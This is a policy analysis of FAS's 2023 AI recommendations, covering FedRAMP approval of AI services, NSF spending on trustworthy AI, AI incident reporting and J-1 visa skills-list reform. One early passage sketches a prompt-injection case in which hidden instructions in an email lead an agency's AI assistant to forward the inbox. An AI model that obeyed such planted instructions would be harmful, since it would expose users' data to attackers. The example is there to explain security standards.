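Recommendation 4 was about security. To get a cloud service through FedRAMP's traditional process, a company first rates how much harm a breach could do. A service rated moderate must meet 323 security requirements from a NIST catalogue, on matters such as encryption, staff access and backups. An independent assessor tests the service and writes a report. An agency that wants to use the service reads the report, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization. FedRAMP then lists the service, and the company keeps reporting new weaknesses.

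A second agency that wants the same service can reuse the assessment, which it must presume adequate under a 2022 statute, and only has to decide whether the service suits its own data. If ten agencies want one chatbot, the company goes through one full assessment and nine shorter reviews instead of ten full assessments.

Cloud-based AI services already needed this approval in 2023, so FAS was partly asking for something that existed. The new part of its request was a set of AI-specific standards for secure data handling, model transparency and resistance to adversarial attacks. Ordinary cloud rules can miss problems in these areas. Suppose an agency's AI assistant reads incoming email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. The assistant may follow those instructions even if the encryption and passwords work as intended.

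A strict standard would have been difficult to write because nobody had a reliable defense against hidden instructions in 2023. If FedRAMP had required such a defense, it might have kept every useful assistant out of government. It could more easily have required companies to report how often standard attacks succeeded and let each agency decide what an assistant could do.

### Faster approval

Biden's order adopted the easier part of the recommendation. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave GSA 90 days to design a framework for prioritizing certain new technologies in FedRAMP's reviews, starting with chatbots, coding tools and image generators. GSA published the final framework in June 2024. The framework changed which products FedRAMP reviewed first, but not the security requirements they had to meet.

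The Trump administration also concentrated on speed. In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Its pilot also let companies apply without an agency sponsor. That August, GSA gave priority to AI chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a company had to guarantee that an agency's data wouldn't be used to train models without permission. This data-handling rule was specific to AI, but it covered only a small part of what FAS had asked for.

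NIST began work in August 2025 on additions to its security catalogue for AI systems. These could eventually supply the missing standards, since FedRAMP already relies on the catalogue, but the General Services Administration (GSA) doesn't appear to have made them a condition of approval. GSA's contract clause includes some of what FAS wanted. GSA described the draft as concerning "basic safeguarding of data" in language model systems, and the final version limits service providers' access to government data to what the contract requires. But FedRAMP's main attraction was a security assessment that the next agency could reuse, and a contract clause doesn't produce one.

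FAS's comment could have influenced the FedRAMP provision in Biden's order, which came later. But the provision has none of the three AI-specific standards that made FAS's proposal distinctive, and the administration was eager to use chatbots, so it had its own reasons to shorten the wait for FedRAMP approval.

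## Research funding, incident reports and visas for researchers

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also wanted the government to fund more research on trustworthy AI, collect reports of AI failures and make it easier for foreign AI researchers to stay. The government seems to have done little about the first two. In December 2024 the State Department did free many Chinese and Indian researchers from the requirement to return home for two years, but it used a method that FAS had proposed in a different document.

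### How much NSF spent on trustworthy AI

NSF had not published a figure for its spending on trustworthy AI, so the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made its own estimate, described in *Trust Issues*. FAS searched NSF's online database for AI terms among grants from the computing directorate, which funds most of NSF's AI research, and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. It drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed those that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by their main purpose. For example, one project studied which features of a resume lead an algorithm to score it highly, and FAS counted it as interpretability research. Another used machine learning on rainfall data to test a hypothesis about the climate, and FAS counted it as an application of AI.

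Trustworthy AI received roughly 10 to 15% of AI funding each year, with no clear trend. Robustness, meaning reliability in unfamiliar situations, got about 6%, and interpretability and fairness got about 2% each. Privacy research grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, although FAS's summary of the study gives 0.1% and about 5%. Including grants with a secondary focus on trustworthy AI brings the total to about 18%.

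NSF spent roughly $800 million a year on AI, so 10 to 15% of that would be $80 million to $120 million. Robustness would account for about $48 million, and interpretability and fairness for $16 million each. FAS put NSF's programs specifically for trustworthy AI at only about $20 million a year. FAS didn't name a target, but raising the share to 25% would have meant spending $200 million, and the extra money would have come out of other AI research unless Congress increased the total.

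These dollar figures are rough, partly because the $800 million covers all of NSF, while FAS's percentages cover one directorate. The samples are also very small. If all 100 grants in a year's sample were about AI and of equal size, a 2% category would contain two grants, and a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% could plausibly produce that result. The real samples were smaller because FAS discarded many of the grants. Pooling all five years makes the averages more reliable but doesn't make trends easier to detect. Even a jump in privacy research from one grant in 100 to six isn't strong evidence of growth, because a difference that large would appear about one time in eight if nothing had changed. FAS told readers to treat its estimates cautiously.

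The sorting also required judgment. Companies want models that work on unfamiliar data too, so one reader could classify a robustness project as trustworthy AI research and another could classify it as capabilities research. This is a problem for FAS's proposal to add a section on trustworthy AI to grant applications and have reviewers favor projects that contribute to it. Applicants could copy the expected wording, as with the compliance statements in recommendation 2. If FAS then repeated its study, it might find a large increase in trustworthy AI research even though the labs were doing much the same work. FAS also suggested separate funding competitions for specific problems, which would be harder to win by rewording an application.

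FAS argued for more spending mainly on the grounds that companies may neglect this research and academics can usefully do it. That seems right for fairness, which isn't always profitable. The argument is weaker for robustness, since customers will pay for a product that fails less often. FAS also wanted NSF to concentrate on large models like GPT-4, which few universities could afford to train. A larger share of grants would have had to include computing power and access to the models.

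### NSF's budget since 2023

NSF spent over $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023 and funded about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program funds research on keeping AI systems safe as they continue to learn. FAS had already cited this program in its study, so FAS's advice can't have led to it.

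Congress was considering similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills* lists a House proposal of up to $20 million for NSF research on explaining AI decisions, and a Senate committee's encouragement of research on transparency. The House figure is higher than the roughly $16 million that FAS's percentages imply for interpretability. Both proposals came within a week of OSTP's deadline, too soon for the submission to have had much effect on them. CNAS had also asked for NSF safety funding. Congress cut NSF's total budget for 2024 by about 8%, to $9.06 billion, and kept it near that level for 2025.

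President Trump then asked Congress to cut NSF's budget to $3.9 billion for 2026 but keep AI research at its existing level. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion. The administration's plans therefore favored AI over most other fields at NSF, but NSF still doesn't appear to publish the share of funding that goes to trustworthy AI.

The administration favors some parts of trustworthy AI much more than others. In April 2025 NSF began canceling grants that it associated with diversity programs or misinformation research, which probably hurt fairness research. Three months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for advances in interpretability, control and robustness, and proposed a program led by the Defense Department's research agency with help from NSF. Funding could easily turn out to have risen for robustness and fallen for fairness, and FAS's single percentage would not show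 the difference.

### How an incident database would work

FAS wanted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to record AI-related breaches, failures and misuse in every industry. Companies would report voluntarily and in confidence. DHS would then share anonymized or combined data with developers, researchers and policymakers.

Suppose a hospital's AI note-taking tool invents a drug allergy and a nurse catches the mistake. The hospital corrects the record and reports the mistake to DHS, which finds that four other hospitals have reported invented details since the same software update. DHS removes the hospitals' names and warns the developer and its other customers. No single hospital could have seen the pattern, and it might not appear in the existing AI Incident Database, which FAS suggested DHS draw on, because that database relies heavily on news reports.

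The main objection is that companies will not report the incidents that matter most. FAS suggested borrowing methods from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which banks warn one another about cyberattacks. A bank that reports an attack is a victim, and it benefits when other banks report theirs. But a lender that reports that its AI model rejected qualified Black applicants may be giving evidence to regulators or people who want to sue. FAS's summary includes confidentiality but no protection from penalties. Removing names wouldn't help the largest developers much, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one was involved.

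Aviation has a better model. Pilots have reported their mistakes to a confidential NASA program since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which penalizes violations, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional one if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report. Operators must also report accidents. An AI database could work in the same way, with compulsory reports of serious harm and voluntary reports of near misses. FAS's summary covers only voluntary reports.

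That part would still be useful for spotting attacks and shared faults. But it couldn't show whether AI was getting safer, because a company that reported every error would look worse than one that reported none.

### What the government built instead

DHS does not appear to have built the database. In January 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook also explains what CISA does with that information. It covers attacks on the hospital's note-taking tool but not the invented allergy.

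Some members of Congress wanted to go further. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to create a public database for voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents, an idea very close to FAS's. A House bill that year would have given NIST related work, but neither bill passed. A California law that took effect in January 2026 now requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law addresses the main objection to FAS's plan in the most extreme cases, but it doesn't cover the hospital or nearly any other business that uses AI.

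The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing center for AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that DHS, the Commerce Department's CAISI and the White House's cyber office were supposed to set it up. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the center was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He didn't want it to duplicate what companies already had. IT-ISAC, an existing center for technology companies, had made a similar point, judging by the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The new center does not seem to have opened since.

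Sharing information with the government became legally riskier. DHS closed an important forum for working with industry in March 2025, and that September Congress let lapse a law that protected companies from liability when they shared cyber information, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). Congress later revived the protections, but only through short extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026, so a company's lawyers have little basis for approving a voluntary report.

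The government did build a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form one with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for flaws, verify them and decide which to fix first. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from several industries. It works inside CISA's existing system for vulnerability reports, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains.

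Gold Eagle mainly uses AI to find vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, in software of all kinds. FAS wanted its database to record incidents in which AI itself had already failed. Someone who finds a way to steal patient records through the hospital's software could report it to Gold Eagle, but the clearinghouse isn't designed for reports of an AI inventing a patient's allergy.

Both share the problem of voluntary reporting. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had few details about how the government would protect them if they reported a flaw, and might hesitate to disclose one that had no fix yet. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027, and that gathering so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. Geller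 (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had oversold the program but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

FAS later published a more ambitious proposal, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They asked Congress to fund a clearinghouse in the Commerce Department for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, and to require developers by law to report them. If a company found that its unreleased model could break into power stations, for example, the clearinghouse could alert the people who defend them before the public learned of it. An incident database would record the same danger only after someone had used it. The 2023 recommendation involved a different department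 and a different kind of report, and relied more on voluntary cooperation.

### The two-year home rule

The two-year home rule delays permanent residence and certain work visas for some researchers on J-1 exchange visas. The State Department's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) explains that the rule applies, among others, to people from countries that "clearly" require their field of expertise. The department names those countries and fields on the Exchange Visitor Skills List. The rule also covers people whose own government or the US government paid for their exchange.

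A researcher can avoid the rule by getting an individual waiver. For an interested government agency waiver, a federal agency tells the State Department that the person's work serves the national interest. The department then makes a recommendation to immigration officials, who make the final decision. Researchers can also ask their home government to state that it doesn't object to a waiver, but that government may want them back.

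The State Department can instead take a country or field off the list. This frees everyone covered only because of that entry, and nobody has to apply. People covered for another reason, such as a government-funded visit, would still need a waiver.

Both methods are in tension with the purpose of the rule, which is to let poorer countries benefit from the skills their citizens gain abroad. The United States would gain from keeping an AI researcher from a country that has very few, but that country could lose a good deal. This objection is much weaker for China. Two months before the submission, Kaushik and Sykes (2023) pointed out in an FAS brief, *State Department Must Urgently Update the Exchange Visitor Skills List*, that China produced twice as many STEM master's graduates as the United States and led the world in 37 of 44 important technologies by one count. The list still treated China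 as short of computer scientists. They added that China had started refusing waivers to its own citizens, which kept the rule in force for those citizens.

### The revised skills list

Kaushik and Sykes wanted the department to remove China's STEM fields from the list, which had last been updated in 2009, and to update it regularly using data. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the State Department 120 days to consider new criteria and an updated list. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the order's immigration instructions does not include agency waivers, the subject of recommendation 6.

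The department was still working on the list in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Executive Order Spurs New Look at Exchange Visa Skills List* (2024). It didn't invite public comments because it considered the list a matter of foreign affairs, but some people sent their views anyway, including the immigration law firm Fragomen (2024), which wrote to the White House office that reviews regulations. That office cleared the update in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exchange Visa ‘Skills List’ Update Finishes White House Review* (2024). The new list took effect on December 9, six weeks before Trump revoked the order.

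The State Department chose countries mainly by income per person, adjusted for local prices:

- A country below $7,500 a year generally stays on the list.
- A country between $7,500 and $15,000 stays if it is small or has lost many people to emigration.
- A country above $15,000 generally comes off.

China came off the list along with more than 30 other countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent* (2024). The University of Colorado Boulder's *Updated Exchange Visitor Skills List released* (2024) lists India, South Korea and Brazil among them. The change also applied to people who had arrived under the old list. But the department kept the same fields for the remaining countries, including artificial intelligence.

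The revision probably helped far more people than a simpler waiver process could have, because agencies approve waivers one person at a time. *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of Biden's order, reports that nearly 37,000 J-1 visas went to professors and other visiting scholars in 2022. Nearly 40% of them, or almost 15,000, went to people from China and India, two of the countries that came off the list. Not all of those scholars were subject to the rule, and most were presumably not AI researchers.

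The department's decision fits Kaushik and Sykes's brief quite well. The department removed China from the skills list, used economic data and promised to review the list every three years. Any credit FAS deserves is for the May brief, since FAS's summary of the July submission doesn't mention the skills list.

### Agency waivers in 2026

In recommendation 6, FAS asked for a clear and predictable way for AI researchers to seek agency waivers, and offered the Defense Department's process as a model. NSF has since revised its own process but kept the two-part structure. The current version of NSF's *J-1 Visa Waiver Requests*, which is undated but was online by July 2026, describes a "new two-part process". A 2009 version already described two parts, an initial screening followed by a full application for those who passed. NSF allowed one request per person and no reconsideration, as it still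 does.

The current process has a standard inquiry form and more detailed instructions for the sponsor's letter, both in line with FAS's advice. But NSF now considers only people who work on research it funds, and their contribution must be integral to the project's success. In 2009 it asked for a grant number if there was one and did not say that funding was required. A visiting AI researcher at a university lab without NSF money could have asked NSF for a waiver then, but would now have to persuade another agency. FAS wanted OSTP to coordinate improvements across agencies, and there is no sign that OSTP did so.

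The home rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List* page. On the department's three-year schedule, the next review is due around December 2027. A waiver or exemption from the rule removes only one obstacle to staying. In January 2026 the department paused immigrant visas for citizens of 75 countries, including many poor ones, and the pause also covers citizens of those countries who are free of the home rule.
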